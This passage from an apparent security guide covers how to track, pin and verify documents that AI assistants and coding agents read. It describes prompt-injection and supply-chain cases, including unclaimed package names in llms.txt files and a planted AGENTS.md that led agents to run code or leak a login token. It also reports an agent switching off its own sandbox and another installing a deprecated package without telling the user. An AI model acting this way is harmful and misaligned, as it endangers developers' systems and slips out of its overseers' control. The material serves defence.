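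How long to collect logs depends on the rarest source that matters. If a page feeds one answer in 10,000 and the shop gives 10,000 answers a day, a one-day log has a 37% chance of missing the page and a one-week log about 0.1%. A coding agent does far fewer tasks, perhaps 40 a week, so a guide that it opens in one task out of 100 has a 20% chance of being missing from even a four-week log. These figures assume steady use, but a page on Christmas returns or a guide to the yearly database upgrade is used mostly at one time of year. Someone therefore has to keep adding new addresses to the list as they appear in the logs.

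### One record per source

Five fields are enough to begin with: the source's address, its owner, who can edit it, how the system reads it, and what it can cause. These are the records for the shop's returns page and the database installation guide.

| Address | Owner | Who can edit it | How the system reads it | What it can cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returns page on the appliance maker's site | The maker, which has a supply contract with the shop | The maker's web staff and their agency; anyone who takes over the site or its domain | Indexed copy, refreshed nightly | Wrong return period in up to 200 answers a day; no payments or commands |
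| Installation guide on the database vendor's site | The vendor, which has no contract with the developer | The vendor's writers and any outside contributors; the owners of every linked page and every package in the guide | Live, during the task | Commands on the developer's computer, with the developer's permissions |

"The vendor" would be a poor entry in the third column, because many people can edit a company's pages, and some of them work elsewhere. The last column depends on the system's permissions and hardly at all on the document's purpose. If the shop later lets its assistant issue refunds, the returns page can directly cost the shop money, and the record is out of date even though the page hasn't changed. That column is worth reviewing whenever the assistant gets a new tool.

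### Dependencies that only the prose mentions

The record for the installation guide includes linked pages and packages because written instructions can depend on other things without declaring them. Jia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Skills Are Not Islands*, measured how common this is in skill files. They downloaded 1.43 million skills that the SkillsMP marketplace listed in June 2026, and built a program to find the other skills, software packages and outside services that each one relied on. Only 1.40% of the skills had a field that could declare dependencies, but 36.60% had at least one dependency. Much of the evidence for these dependencies was in ordinary sentences and code samples, such as an install command.

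Inventory tools for conventional software read dependency files, so they miss most of a skill's dependencies. The best of five such tools scored 0.25 on 500 skills labelled by hand by two researchers, where 1 means finding every dependency and reporting nothing else. The comparison is a little unfair because these tools don't look for skills or services. The best score on packages alone was 0.58. A general language model with a fixed prompt scored 0.52 overall, and Jia and colleagues' program scored 0.95.

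Skills also load other skills. In the most extreme case in the collection, a skill for designing web pages in the style of Windows 95 declares no packages and depends directly on three other skills, but the full chain brings in 1,754 packages. The median skill has only half as many indirect dependencies as direct ones. Still, skills inherit 72% of their npm packages and 73% of their PyPI packages from other skills (npm and PyPI are the main public registries for JavaScript and Python). A reviewer who reads only the first file will miss these inherited packages. At least one public skill still referred to postmark-mcp, the email server whose author had secretly copied users' messages.

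The exact percentages may be off for two reasons. Jia and colleagues chose the 500 test skills to include many dependencies, so a program that is right nine times out of ten on that sample may raise relatively more false alarms among the many skills that have no dependencies. The program must also work out which skill an author meant in order to follow a chain, and 59% of skills share a name with at least one other. Neither problem seems large enough to explain the gap between 1.40% and 36.60%.

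The team can scan the prose before the first installation to list what the agent might fetch. The logs then show which items on the list the agent uses, and anything the scan missed.

### The name still belongs to the same party

People who rely on a source usually take several things about it for granted, including who controls its domain name. Domain registrations expire, and if the owner doesn't renew, someone else can register the name, and every old link then leads to the new owner's site. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues examined this risk in collections of training images. The publishers distributed lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloaded the images later, when some of the domains had expired. Carlini and colleagues calculated that for $60 they could have bought enough expired domains to control 0.01%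 of the images in either of two large collections.

Domains can also change owners through an ordinary sale. Polyfill.io served a script that helped old browsers display modern pages, and website owners loaded it directly from that domain. In February 2024 a company called Funnull bought the domain and the project's GitHub account. That June the security company Sansec reported that the script, then used by more than 100,000 websites, was redirecting some mobile visitors to a betting site without any change to the websites' own code.

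Even a domain used only as an example can become a risk. Documentation writers often need a made-up address, and IANA, the body that coordinates internet names, reserves a few domains beginning with "example" for them. Many writers instead used the .com domain called "third-party", which has a real owner. According to the Russian magazine Хакер (2026), Manifold Security found links to it in more than 1,700 public code repositories, including documentation for Chromium and Vercel, skill files and MCP servers. Since at least June 2026, the domain has shown Windows users a page that tries to trick them into running a malicious command. Manifold could not determine when or how the domain changed owners, and nobody has reported an infection that began with a link in documentation. The company also found 13 other unreserved domains used as placeholders, two of which already lead some visitors to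 scams.

Checking this assumption means looking up each domain's registration and saving the registrar, creation date and expiry date with the source. If the domain was created after the document that links to it, it probably lapsed and someone else registered it. A sale doesn't change the creation date, so this lookup can miss one. The "third-party" domain dates from 1996, so the lookup would not have raised suspicion. For important suppliers, it is better to have a named person to ask.

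### The llms.txt field test

Some documents contain package or domain names that nobody has registered. Pandex, an Israeli start-up, tested what agents do with these names, and the results became public in August 2026. Schneier (2026) reports the scale of the study in *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks*, a post on his security blog. The researchers scanned 6,214 live domains of defence contractors, Fortune 500 companies and large technology firms. They found 8,265 llms.txt files and longer llms-full.txt companions. Of these, 120 files, each on a different site, contained at least one unregistered package or domain name.

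TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* lists human error, renamed or abandoned packages, copying mistakes and text made up by a language model as likely causes. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers easily trick Fortune-500 companies' AI agents into running arbitrary code* adds expired domains and abandoned addresses on hosting services, which anyone can claim. It also notes that the file never appears in a visitor's browser, so its owner can easily forget to update it. For the same reason, few customers are likely to report a mistake in it.

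The researchers registered a handful of the unclaimed names and published harmless packages under them. Each machine that ran one of these packages contacted the researchers' server and reported which programs had started the installation. The first contact from a Fortune 500 company came within an hour. A few dozen more followed from other Fortune 500 companies and start-ups, and the reports showed that Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Nous Research's Hermes had been involved. The vendors' files already contained the names, so the researchers only had to register them and did not need to edit the files.

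The published accounts disagree on the counts. Tom's Hardware gives 8,565 files and 237 references to missing names, while Хакер's *Ошибки в llms.txt вынуждают Claude, Codex и Hermes запускать чужой код* (2026) and Mondo's *Popularni AI agenti uhvaćeni u opasnom propustu* give 8,265 and 227. Each pair differs by a single digit, so someone may have miscopied the figures. We can't settle the counts by going with the majority, because TechRadar and Хакер both credit the same Ars Technica article. Tom's Hardware also reports the first contact after four minutes, which is consistent with "within an hour".

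Хакер and Mondo both report that an unknown outsider, not the researchers, had already registered one of the unclaimed names on npm and uploaded malware under it. The name appeared in an npx command for a helper program, in a file on the website of Clerk, which supplies login systems. Clerk corrected the problem after the researchers' warning. It told the press that agents were safe if they had installed the helper from Clerk's own package, which has a different name. This makes sense, because npx looks for a program already in the project before it downloads anything. The same command could therefore run Clerk's program on one computer and the outsider's on another. Mondo adds that nobody knows whether the malware infected anyone.

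The researchers also asked agents to build and run a small project from a vendor's documentation, without mentioning llms.txt. According to Tom's Hardware, GPT-5 Luna and Sol ran the researchers' package at least 90% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.8, at medium effort, ran it 30% of the time.

The field results can't give a rate like that, since nobody knows how many agents read the 120 files and installed nothing. A list of the programs behind an installation also doesn't prove where the model got the name, so some installations may have come from another page with the same mistake. The scan is more useful for planning. About 1.9% of the domains had a faulty file. If a company's agents read the documentation of 50 similar vendors whose mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one vendor has a free name in its file is roughly 60%.

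Aker and Banks of Black Hills Information Security, who discussed the test on the podcast *AI Security Ops*, see the risk as a new form of an old one. Banks used to look for recently expired domains for his own authorised break-in tests, and criminals have long published packages under misspelt names. Banks disputes the researchers' claim that today's safeguards don't cover the problem, because he runs his agents in a container with access only to the data they need. He also says Claude has sometimes switched off its built-in sandbox to finish a job he gave it, which is a good argument for putting the barrier outside the agent.

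The weakness is old, and containment would limit the damage, but it would not identify which documents have the problem. A script can do that by extracting every package name and domain from a document and checking that each has an owner and that the owner is the expected one. These names belong in the source's record, because an alert for changes to the document's text will not go off when only the ownership of a name changes.

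### The owner still serves what the reviewer saw

A review covers only the version the reviewer read. The owner can change the text afterwards, as Invariant Labs did with a tool description after the user had approved the tool. A team that approves a skill by name can also end up loading another author's skill instead of the one it reviewed. Jia and colleagues found that over 99% of skills with a shared name differed in content.

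The software a skill installs can also change while the skill's text stays the same, because many skills contain install commands without a version number. The agent then gets whatever version the registry or the local machine supplies that day. Jia and colleagues found 3,413 skills that depended in this way on axios, a popular JavaScript package that attackers had compromised. Of these skills, 98% depended on it only through another skill.

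To check whether a source has changed since it was reviewed, the team keeps the text the reviewer read and compares it with the text the application received last week. For web pages, it should compare the extracted text, because a new advert changes the hash of the whole file. The team cannot make this comparison if its logs record only the addresses of sources and not the text received.

### Everyone receives the same text

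Carlini and colleagues called their attack *split-view poisoning* because the people who compiled a collection saw one version of an image and those who downloaded it later received another. Two readers can also get different versions at the same moment. The altered polyfill script ran only on certain mobile devices at certain hours, and did nothing if it detected a site's administrator. On the "third-party" domain, Windows users see the trap, while macOS and Linux users are told their system is not supported. According to Хакер, Ax Sharma, Manifold's head of research, told the press that an automatic scanner running on Linux may therefore find nothing wrong.

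Most such differences are innocent. Websites vary their pages by country, language and device, and an appliance maker may well offer 30 days in one country and 14 in another. If the shop's server is in a foreign data centre, the assistant could read genuine terms that don't apply to the shop's customers.

A simple check is to fetch a page from the application's own server and from an ordinary office computer with a different operating system, within the same minute, and compare the text. Any difference needs an explanation. Matching text is less conclusive, because an attacker can target visitors by time of day or by features that neither machine has.

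### Somebody upstream reviews edits

A project's formal review step may provide little protection, as with the Context Hub maintainers who merged their own contributions. For llms.txt files, there may be no review at all. webhosting.today (2026) found 110 hosting and infrastructure companies that publish one, and reports that none had a scanner, monitor, human check or signature that would detect a change. Some companies may have internal alarms that outsiders can't see, but customers have no grounds for assuming so.

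Some sources are no longer maintained. In one of Glow Labs' examples, the agent chose an older MCP server from an archived repository over GitHub's own. Glow Labs found four high-severity flaws in the old reference servers. The worst was in a server that lets an agent control a browser. An attacker could use an injected instruction to make the server start any program on the machine, although the developer had approved only web browsing. The maintainers replied that they had archived the server in May 2025 and would not release a fix from that repository.

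If a source has a public edit history, a team can count how many of its last twenty edits were approved by someone other than the author, and how quickly. Otherwise, the team has to ask the source's owner whether one employee can publish changes without anyone else's approval. If the owner doesn't answer, the team should record that nobody reviews the edits.

### Popular sources are safe

The deprecated servers that Glow Labs counted have been downloaded more than 17.3 million times since July 2025, and five of them are among the hundred most popular MCP packages on npm. Part of this popularity may sustain itself, because models learned the names when the packages were current, and agents keep installing them, which keeps the download counts high enough to look like a recommendation.

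High download counts also make a package harder to remove. According to Help Net Security, npm does not let an owner withdraw a package if it had 300 or more downloads in the previous week, if it has more than one owner, or if other public packages rely on it. The old GitHub server had 185,239 downloads in a week. Its owners can still mark it as deprecated, but in one session an agent looked up the package, received the deprecation notice, and installed it anyway without telling the user.

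Download counts give some indication of how attractive a source is to attackers. Reuse among skills is heavily concentrated. Just 20 skills receive 14% of the links that Jia and colleagues found between skills, so an edit to one of the 20 would spread widely. The date of the last release and the owner's answers to security reports are better evidence of care than download counts, and both are usually public.

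### The text informs and does not command

The shop treats the returns page as information, but the model receives it in the same stream as its instructions. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026) reports how easily an agent can take a text as instructions. Forever Security found an AGENTS.md file on a customer's computer. This is the usual name for a file that holds a project's standing instructions to coding agents. Someone had disguised the file as ordinary engineering guidelines, and nobody knew how it had got there. A website can save a file to the Downloads folder without the user's approval. Codex follows such files only in folders it trusts, and it trusts the Downloads folder once the user has worked there with Codex.

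In Forever's tests, Codex ran the package that the file requested in more than 90% of attempts, most of which used a harmless stand-in for the malware. The researchers found Claude Code much harder to fool and wrote a different file for it. About half the time, Claude Code changed a setting that sent the user's login token to their server. The attacks were too different for these rates to rank the two products. The file's length and tone mattered, because agents refuse a short request to install a package but accepted one in a 13 KB file of dull guidelines. In both cases the agent trusted the file because of its name and location, though anyone could have written it.

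The assumption is false for the installation guide, because the developer wants the agent to follow it. Hertz, one of the llms.txt researchers, told an interviewer quoted by Schneier that agents treat vendor documentation "as ground truth". The record should therefore state which sources may direct the system's actions and which may only supply facts. A team can test a source of the second kind by adding a harmless instruction to a private copy, such as a request to end the answer with a certain word, and checking whether the system follows it. If it does, text in that source can direct the system's actions, but a negative result doesn't rule this out, because a better-worded instruction might still work.

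### Ranking the sources

A shop with 2,000 pages cannot test all of these assumptions for every page, so it has to decide which pages to check first. An edit does harm only if someone can make it and a system acts on it, which suggests scoring each page on both factors and multiplying the scores.

| Score | Who can change the document or anything it leads to | What the system may do on its word without a person's approval |
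|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only the operator's own staff | Nothing, because a person reads the output first |
| 2 | A known party under contract | Give a customer an answer or a price |
| 3 | Strangers, or whoever claims a name | Run commands, move money, send data or change settings |

The returns page scores 2 × 2 = 4. The installation guide scores 3 × 3 = 9. The guide would still score 9 if the developer signed a support contract with the vendor, because the first score depends on the least trusted party that can affect the result, including the owners of linked pages and packages. If the shop's assistant gained the power to issue refunds, the returns page would rise to 6. Among sources with equal scores, those that feed more answers come first, so the returns page comes well ahead of a supplier's page that feeds five answers a day. A source that fails the ownership check gets a 3 for its editors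 until someone finds out who they are.

The scores only set the order of work. A set of commands that the company's own staff maintain scores 1 × 3 = 3, which puts it below the returns page. A team that worries about careless or dishonest colleagues could reasonably start instead with everything that scores 3 in the last column.

### What a reviewer should ask to see

An auditor can check the inventory without understanding the application by picking 30 different addresses at random from last week's logs and looking for each one in the list. If a tenth of the addresses in use were missing from the list, a sample of ten would include none of the missing ones 35% of the time, compared with 4% for a sample of 30. The auditor has to sample distinct addresses, because sampling individual requests would mostly return the busiest pages, which everyone already knows about.

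For the highest-scoring sources, the auditor should ask for a list of the packages and domains each document mentions, who owns them, and when someone last checked them. The team should also be able to show the text it approved and the text the system most recently received, and to name the person who can approve a new source. If the inventory exactly matches the settings files, the auditor should ask which logs the inventory came from.

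## Choosing between live reading, a delayed copy and a fixed version

Once a team knows which documents its system reads, it has to decide how soon an edit to each one should reach the model. The system can read the document live, use a delayed copy that adopts new text only after a waiting period, or use a fixed version that stays the same until a person approves another.

| | Live reading | Delayed copy | Fixed version |
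|---|---|---|---|
| Freshness | Current | Late by the waiting period | Late until the next review |
| Exposure to bad edits | All of them, at once | Those that outlast the wait | Those that a reviewer approves |
| Running cost | A fetch for each request, and no answer when the site is down | Storage and regular fetches | Storage and a person's time for each update |
| Permission to keep copies | Mainly for logs | Needed | Needed, perhaps for years |

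The last row is easy to overlook. The text on a public page usually belongs to someone, and permission to read it does not always include permission to store it. Open licences give that permission in advance. Wikipedia's, for example, lets anyone copy the text if they credit it and share adaptations under the same terms. Paid data feeds are often stricter, and a contract may limit how long a customer can keep the records. The law on internal copies differs between countries, so a company needs legal advice on the sources that matter most to it. The shop can also ask the appliance maker for a clause in their supply contract that permits stored copies and promises notice of changes. If an owner refuses, it may be acceptable to store only a hash of each day's text, which will show that the text has changed but can't be used to recover the old wording.

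### What a waiting period filters out

A nightly refresh did not reduce the average harm from a mistake that the supplier corrected after three hours, because the refresh copied whatever the page showed at that moment. With a waiting period, the application fetches the page regularly but adopts new text only if the page still shows it three days later. If the supplier changes "14" back to "30" after two days, the shop never uses the 14.

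The application has to discard any candidate version that the page's owner replaces within three days. If it simply served the page as it stood three days ago, customers would still see the mistaken figure for two full days, only later. However, if a page's text changes every day, no version lasts three days and the copy never updates.

Developers of pub, the package manager for the Dart language, have discussed a similar rule. *Package managers need to cool down* (2026), a survey of waiting periods in software tools, reports that they have asked whether to skip a version if a newer one came out shortly afterwards, since the quick follow-up probably fixed something.

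### The calculation for the returns page

The shop uses the returns page for 200 answers a day. If it reads the page live and the supplier corrects a bad edit after two days, customers get 400 wrong answers. Waiting three days before using any edit avoids all of them, but it also delays each genuine change by three days, which produces 600 wrong answers.

Suppose there are *b* such bad edits and *g* genuine changes a year. Live reading then produces 400*b* wrong answers a year and the delayed copy produces 600*g*. If every wrong answer does equal harm, the delayed copy is better only when *b* is more than 1.5 times *g*. For a supplier that changes its terms once a year and makes one such mistake every four years, live reading would give an average of 100 wrong answers a year, and the delayed copy 600.

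The general condition is:

*b* / *g* > (waiting period / life of a bad edit) × (harm of a late answer / harm of a badly edited answer)

The number of customers cancels out. A waiting period helps only if it outlasts the bad edit, so the first fraction is always greater than 1. If the harms are equal, then no waiting period is worthwhile on a page that has more genuine changes than short-lived bad edits, which is probably true of most company pages.

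The case for a delayed copy is even weaker when mistakes last longer than the wait. If the supplier takes ten days to notice an error, the shop adopts the error on day three and the correction on day thirteen. Customers then get 2,000 wrong answers, as many as with live reading. The shop can reduce this to 1,400 by letting the application return to text it had already accepted without the three-day wait.

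The harms are seldom equal, though. A late answer may promise a customer 30 days when the supplier now allows 14, and the shop might have to pay for the returned mixer. A bad edit that makes the policy look stricter than it is denies customers a right they have. If the shop considers the bad edit three times as harmful as the late answer, the break-even ratio falls from 1.5 to 0.5.

If someone reviewed a fixed version every 30 days, it would pick up genuine changes an average of 15 days late, resulting in 3,000 wrong answers per change. Even if the reviewer rejected every bad edit, a fixed version would be justified only if there were at least 7.5 bad edits for each genuine change.

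### When a bad edit can run code

The balance is very different for the database installation guide. Suppose a company's coding agents open it five times a day, and each use of an outdated guide wastes $50 of a developer's time. A three-day wait then costs $750 for each genuine change. Suppose also that a hostile edit stays in the guide for two days before the vendor removes it, and that it makes an agent run code that steals the company's access keys, at a total cost of $500,000. The first run gives the attacker the keys, so further runs add little to the loss.

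The break-even ratio is now 750 / 500,000, or one hostile edit for every 667 genuine changes. If the vendor revises the guide monthly, the wait pays for itself if such an attack happens more often than about once every 56 years. The dollar figures are illustrative, but the conclusion is not very sensitive to them. With a loss of $50,000, the threshold would be one attack every five and a half years.

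This assumes that receiving a genuine change late wastes only time. Waiting can do serious harm in one case, when the change removes a dangerous command or announces a security fix. Sonatype's *Software Dependency Cooldowns Are a Symptom, Not a Strategy* likewise objects to waiting periods for packages because they delay a maintainer's urgent fix as well as an attacker's release. Sonatype sells software supply-chain security, but the point is correct.

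Update tools partly solve the problem by letting security fixes skip the wait. They identify these fixes using public databases of known flaws. Installation guides have no equivalent database, so a person has to confirm an urgent correction with the vendor through a separate channel and then release it early. The word "urgent" in the guide is not evidence, because an attacker can write it too.

### What waiting periods have done for packages

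Attacks on popular packages tend to be short. In September 2025, an attacker tricked an npm maintainer into giving up a password and published harmful versions of chalk, debug and about a dozen other packages, which together have more than two billion downloads a week. According to GitHub's *The case for a cooldown*, the harmful versions were available for roughly two hours. Datadog Security Labs' *Dependency cooldowns* gives about three hours for the harmful axios releases and about four for those in another npm attack, s1ngularity. William Woodruff, an early advocate of waiting periods, examined ten attacks and found that eight had lasted less than a week.

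Software companies differ on how long to wait before updating. Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing dependency updates, now waits three days by default unless the update fixes a security flaw. Snyk's tool waits 21 days. Microsoft's code editor VS Code waits two hours before automatically updating most extensions, which would have been barely enough in the chalk attack.

*An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,462 popular projects that used Dependabot. Only 135 adopted a waiting period in the first ten months the feature was available, before GitHub made it the default. Of the configurations that set a general delay, 64.3% used seven days. This is weak evidence that seven days is the right length. Warnings from automatic security checkers prompted 43 of the 75 adoptions that had purely security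 motives, and one such checker, zizmor, flags any delay shorter than seven days by default. The study also didn't measure how many attacks the delay stopped.

The short attack times come from well-known incidents, which people noticed partly because the packages were popular. *Pinning Is Futile* (He, Vasilescu and Kästner, 2025) cites older research by Ohm and colleagues in which harmful packages lasted an average of 209 days before removal. A few very old packages can raise such an average, but the gap between hours and months suggests that obscure packages get much less attention.

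A waiting period works only if somebody examines the new version while everyone else waits. Security companies scan new releases on npm, but hardly anyone outside the appliance maker is likely to check its returns page. The 209-day figure is probably the better guide for most source documents. GitHub adds that a wait does little against a dormant backdoor, a maintainer who turns hostile or a compromised build system.

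The application should also count the wait from the day it first saw the new text, because other dates can make a new version look old. For GitHub Actions, which run automated jobs such as building and testing software, Dependabot counts from the date of the underlying code change. *Package managers need to cool down* points out that a version prepared 100 days ago and released yesterday therefore passes a seven-day check. Relying on a web page's "last updated" line can cause the same mistake, because the page's owner writes it.

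### Why a version label is not enough

A team that wants a fixed version can pin it by label or by hash. In Git, which most software projects use to record changes, each saved state of the files is a *commit* with its own hash. A *tag* is a readable label, such as v45, that points to a commit. The project's owners can move a tag to a different commit, so a team that pins by tag may later get different files. Pinning by hash avoids this because, in practice, no two commits have the same hash.

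In March 2025 an attacker exploited this difference in tj-actions/changed-files, a GitHub Action that lists which files a proposed code change affects. OSV's *GHSA-mrrh-fwg8-r2c3* (2025) reports that the attack affected more than 23,000 repositories. Many of them referred to the action by a version label, which looked like a fixed version.

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reconstructed the attack. The attacker disguised a harmful commit as the work of an automated update helper and added it to one of the helper's genuine requests. The project merged that request automatically. The attacker then redirected the project's existing labels to the harmful commit. According to GCVE (2025), this affected labels v1 to v45.0.7 on 14 and 15 March.

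Any job that requested one of those labels now ran the attacker's code, although its own configuration had not changed. The code copied passwords and access keys from the build machine's memory into the job's log. StepSecurity, another security company, detected the attack on 14 March. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, told users in its alert on the incident (2025) to replace every exposed key immediately. It also reported that the attacker may have got in through a second compromised action.

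Rapaport, Pautet and colleagues (*Mutating the "Immutable"*, 2026) later found traces of the attack in an archived copy of the project. On 14 March, 346 labels moved to the same commit, and 340 of them had been stable for at least 148 days. A rule to trust any label more than a few months old would have accepted nearly all of them.

A job pinned to the hash of an earlier commit would have kept running the old code. But a team that pinned the newest hash during the attack would have tied its job to the harmful commit. A matching hash proves only that the files haven't changed since they were pinned, so someone still has to check them before pinning.

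#### How often labels move

Labels also move without any attack. Rapaport and colleagues compared successive archived copies of public repositories from 2016 to 2025 and found 10.2 million altered labels. About 94% of these were deletions, which at least produce an error when someone requests the label. The other 626,008 labels moved, and 68% of the moves changed the files a user would receive. These counts are minimums because the archive copies each project only occasionally.

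Only 0.41% of the repositories with labels were affected, and the study could not determine the owners' motives. Most moves are probably innocent. GitHub has encouraged action developers to move a major label such as v4 to each new v4 release. Popular projects are no safer. Of those with more than 500 stars, GitHub's measure of popularity, 0.75% had altered a label, compared with about 0.02% of those with at most one star.

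The best practice is to record both the label, which people can read, and the hash, which a program can check. Nixpkgs, a large collection of software packages, does this. When Rapaport and colleagues rebuilt packages without stored copies of their sources, three builds stopped because the files a label pointed to no longer matched the recorded hash. Without the hash, those builds could have continued with different code.

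GitHub's *Secure use* describes the full commit hash as the only way to use an action as an unchangeable release, and advises users to check that the hash comes from the original project, not a copy. *An Empirical Study of Complexity, Heterogeneity, and Compliance of GitHub Actions Workflows* (2025) found hashes in only 6.3% of 382 workflow files and labels in 93.7%. Since August 2025, administrators have been able to block workflows that do not use a full hash (GitHub, 2025). *The Custody Envelope Threshold* (2026), a proposal for how institutions should admit outside software, would quarantine or block high-authority actions and those with movable labels.

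#### What the hash leaves out

A hash covers only the files, not anything they load later, such as the packages that many skills install without a version number. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes an attack through this gap that the security company SafeDep demonstrated in January 2026. The attacker could wait until after the review to publish the harmful version of a package, so the reviewer would have nothing harmful to find.

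Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Versioned Transitive Dependency-Closure Binding and Operation-Time Effect Governance for Agent Skills*, propose a stricter check. Their program computes one hash for a skill and everything it relies on, then recomputes it just before any action with lasting effects, such as a payment. If anything has changed, the old approval no longer counts. The program passed 40 prepared test cases but has not been tested with real agents. It also depends on finding every dependency, which is hard. Only 21 of 526 public skills with extra files named all of those files. A remote service is even harder to check because its owner can change its behavior without changing its address or version number.

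### Datasets and product manuals

Hosts that store datasets in Git, such as Hugging Face, let users request a particular revision. A branch name usually returns the newest files, while a commit hash always returns the same ones. If the publisher offered revisions, the shop could pin its parcel weights to one. It would also have to pin the page that states the unit, because reading an old file in kilograms with new documentation in pounds would cause the same kind of error as before.

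Software manuals often have one address for each product version and another that always leads to the newest. A coding agent that works on version 16 of a database should read the manual for version 16. With the general address, it would switch to the instructions for version 17 on the day of the release, even if nobody had upgraded the database. With a version-specific address, a team can just as easily make the reverse error by upgrading the database and forgetting to change the manual's address, so the same configuration file should set both versions.

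Pages with a version number in their address can still change, because vendors correct old manuals. An agent working with version 16 may need a correction made to that version's pages. But if the agent will run commands from the manual, the team should store a copy with its hash and treat each correction as a proposed update.

### What pinning costs

He et al. used simulation to test the case against pinning. They rebuilt the dependencies of real npm projects at five dates over a year. One copy of each project accepted new releases automatically, and the other pinned every direct dependency to the oldest version the project allowed. The simulation included no manual updates.

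The pinned projects averaged 2.70 dependencies with known security flaws, compared with 2.13 for the others, and 8.78 outdated direct dependencies, compared with 5.96. The median project in either group had no dependencies with known flaws, so the extra risk falls on a minority of projects.

Pinning helped less than many security experts expect. It reduced the number of places where a harmful update could enter automatically, but only in projects with fewer than 498 dependencies in total. The published equation gives about 17% fewer such places for a project with 50 dependencies and about 13% more for one with 2,000. The likely reason is that pinning causes more conflicts between package requirements. When requirements conflict, npm installs several versions of a package side by side, and the extra copies bring their own unpinned dependencies.

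The paper's title claims more than its simulation shows. The simulation pinned only direct dependencies, while an application's lockfile fixes all of them. It also assumed that a team would pin its packages and then neglect them for a year. The simulation does show that partial pinning can have all the drawbacks of pinning and few of the benefits. A team that stores an installation guide but lets the agent follow its links to live pages has a similar problem.

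Pinning can also stop security alerts. *Secure use* notes that Dependabot does not send alerts about vulnerable actions pinned by hash. A team that follows GitHub's safest advice therefore has to check for security notices itself.

The damage from an old document depends on whether anyone notices that it is out of date. If a payment company switches off an old interface, code written from a pinned guide fails and a developer investigates. An old returns policy produces wrong answers without an error, and models tend to rely on the text they are given even when their training data is newer. The deprecated MCP servers that coding agents kept installing show a similar effect, because a model's training data is also a fixed copy, which the team did not choose and cannot edit.

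Every pinned document should therefore have an expiry date and a named reviewer. When the date passes, the application can show customers how old the information is or refer them to the live page. The 3,000 wrong answers suggest that a monthly review may be too infrequent, even for a policy that changes about once a year. A program can compare the stored copy with the live page every day and alert the reviewer when they differ.

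### Four kinds of document

**A safety notice** calls for live reading. If a mixer's jug can shatter, a three-day wait leaves customers at risk, whereas a false alarm causes some inconvenience and a few needless returns. Removing a warning requires more caution, because an attacker or a careless editor could delete a genuine one. The application can adopt new warnings immediately and keep an old one until a person confirms its withdrawal.

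**A price list** also calls for live reading, because prices change too often for a three-day delay. The shop can hold back unusually large changes, such as those over 30%, until an employee has checked them. It should also store the price each customer saw, in case of a dispute.

**An API guide**, which tells programmers how to call another company's software, is suited to a fixed version that matches the software in use. Agents turn its text into code, and most corrections can wait a few days for a review. Security corrections and notices of shutdown dates can't wait, so the team should follow the vendor's announcements separately.

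**A community wiki** suits a delayed copy because strangers can edit it, but other people may remove bad edits before they are copied. On Wikipedia, volunteers and automatic programs remove most obvious vandalism within minutes. Believable falsehoods can last much longer, as in 2005, when an invented biography linking the journalist John Seigenthaler to the Kennedy assassinations stayed up for about four months. Reading only revisions that have survived for a day would filter out most obvious vandalism, but even a month's wait would not have filtered out the biography. On a small wiki with few active editors, obvious vandalism may last too, so a fixed copy that someone has read is safer.

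## Checking who published a document and whether it was altered

A person who approves a stored copy of an installation guide can judge its commands, but can't tell from the text who wrote them or whether the copy matches what the vendor published. Four mechanisms provide parts of this information.

| Mechanism | What a successful check proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted connection | The server controls the domain name, and nobody altered the text on the way | Who edited the page on the server, and whether the domain still belongs to the same company |
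| Hash | Two copies are identical | Whether either copy is right |
| Digital signature | Someone with a particular private key signed exactly these bytes | Whose key it is, and whether the signer was careful, honest or under pressure |
| Public append-only log | The document's hash is on a list that everyone can inspect | Whether anyone inspects the list, and whether the text is true |

Almost every web page now arrives over HTTPS, the encrypted version of the web's protocol. The server presents a certificate, which a certificate authority will issue to anyone who can show control of the domain. The company that bought polyfill.io could therefore get a valid certificate as easily as the previous owner. The certificate also identifies the server only during the connection, so a saved page contains nothing an auditor could later use to confirm that the supplier's server sent it.

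A hash is only as trustworthy as its source. The Website Specification, a reference site on good web practice, publishes an index with the address and hash of its own skill file. The index and the file are on the same site, so an attacker who could replace one could probably replace both. The hash is still useful to a reader who saved it earlier, because a new value shows that the file has changed.

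A digital signature lets a reader verify a file without trusting the server that delivers it, provided the reader has the publisher's correct public key. The publisher gives out this key and keeps a matching private key secret. Signing software combines the private key with the file's hash to produce a signature, which anyone with the public key can check but can't create.

A publisher, or a thief with the publisher's key, could still sign one guide for most readers and a different one for a single target. A *transparency log* makes this detectable. It arranges the hashes of its entries in a tree where each node is a hash of the two below it, so the hash at the top depends on every entry. About 20 hashes are enough to prove that a log of a million entries includes a particular document. Another short proof shows that today's log contains all of yesterday's entries unchanged.

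If readers' programs refuse any guide that is missing from the log, an attacker who sends one target a different version has to log that version, and the vendor can spot an entry it did not make. The log's operator could show different lists to different people, so independent observers need to compare the top hashes they receive, each of which summarizes the whole log. The Go programming language has had such a log for its packages since 2019. It records the hash of a package version when someone first requests it, and other users' tools then reject a copy that differs.

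### One signed release, step by step

Suppose the database vendor publishes its installation guide in numbered releases, and release 42 has 30 pages. A program computes the hash of each page and writes a *manifest*, a file that lists the product, the release number, the 30 page names and hashes, and an expiry date 14 days away. An employee signs the manifest. This one signature protects all 30 pages, because the hash of an altered page would no longer match the one in the manifest.

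A company whose coding agents use the guide then runs these checks before any agent sees the new text:

1. **Key.** The program checks the signature with the public key that the vendor supplied when the two companies signed their support contract. If the program downloaded the key together with the guide, an attacker could supply both.
2. **Product.** The manifest must name the guide for the database version in use. The vendor may sign many manuals with one key, and a genuine manifest for another product would pass the signature check.
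3. **Release number.** It must not be lower than the last one the company accepted.
4. **Expiry.** The date must lie in the future, according to a clock that the attacker can't set.
5. **Pages.** The program computes the hash of every page it downloaded and rejects any page that is missing, extra or different.
6. **Storage.** It saves the pages with the manifest, the signature, the key's identifier and the time of the check.

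If a check fails, the agents can keep using the previous release while somebody contacts the vendor. After an incident, the stored record shows which text the agents had and that the vendor's key had signed it.

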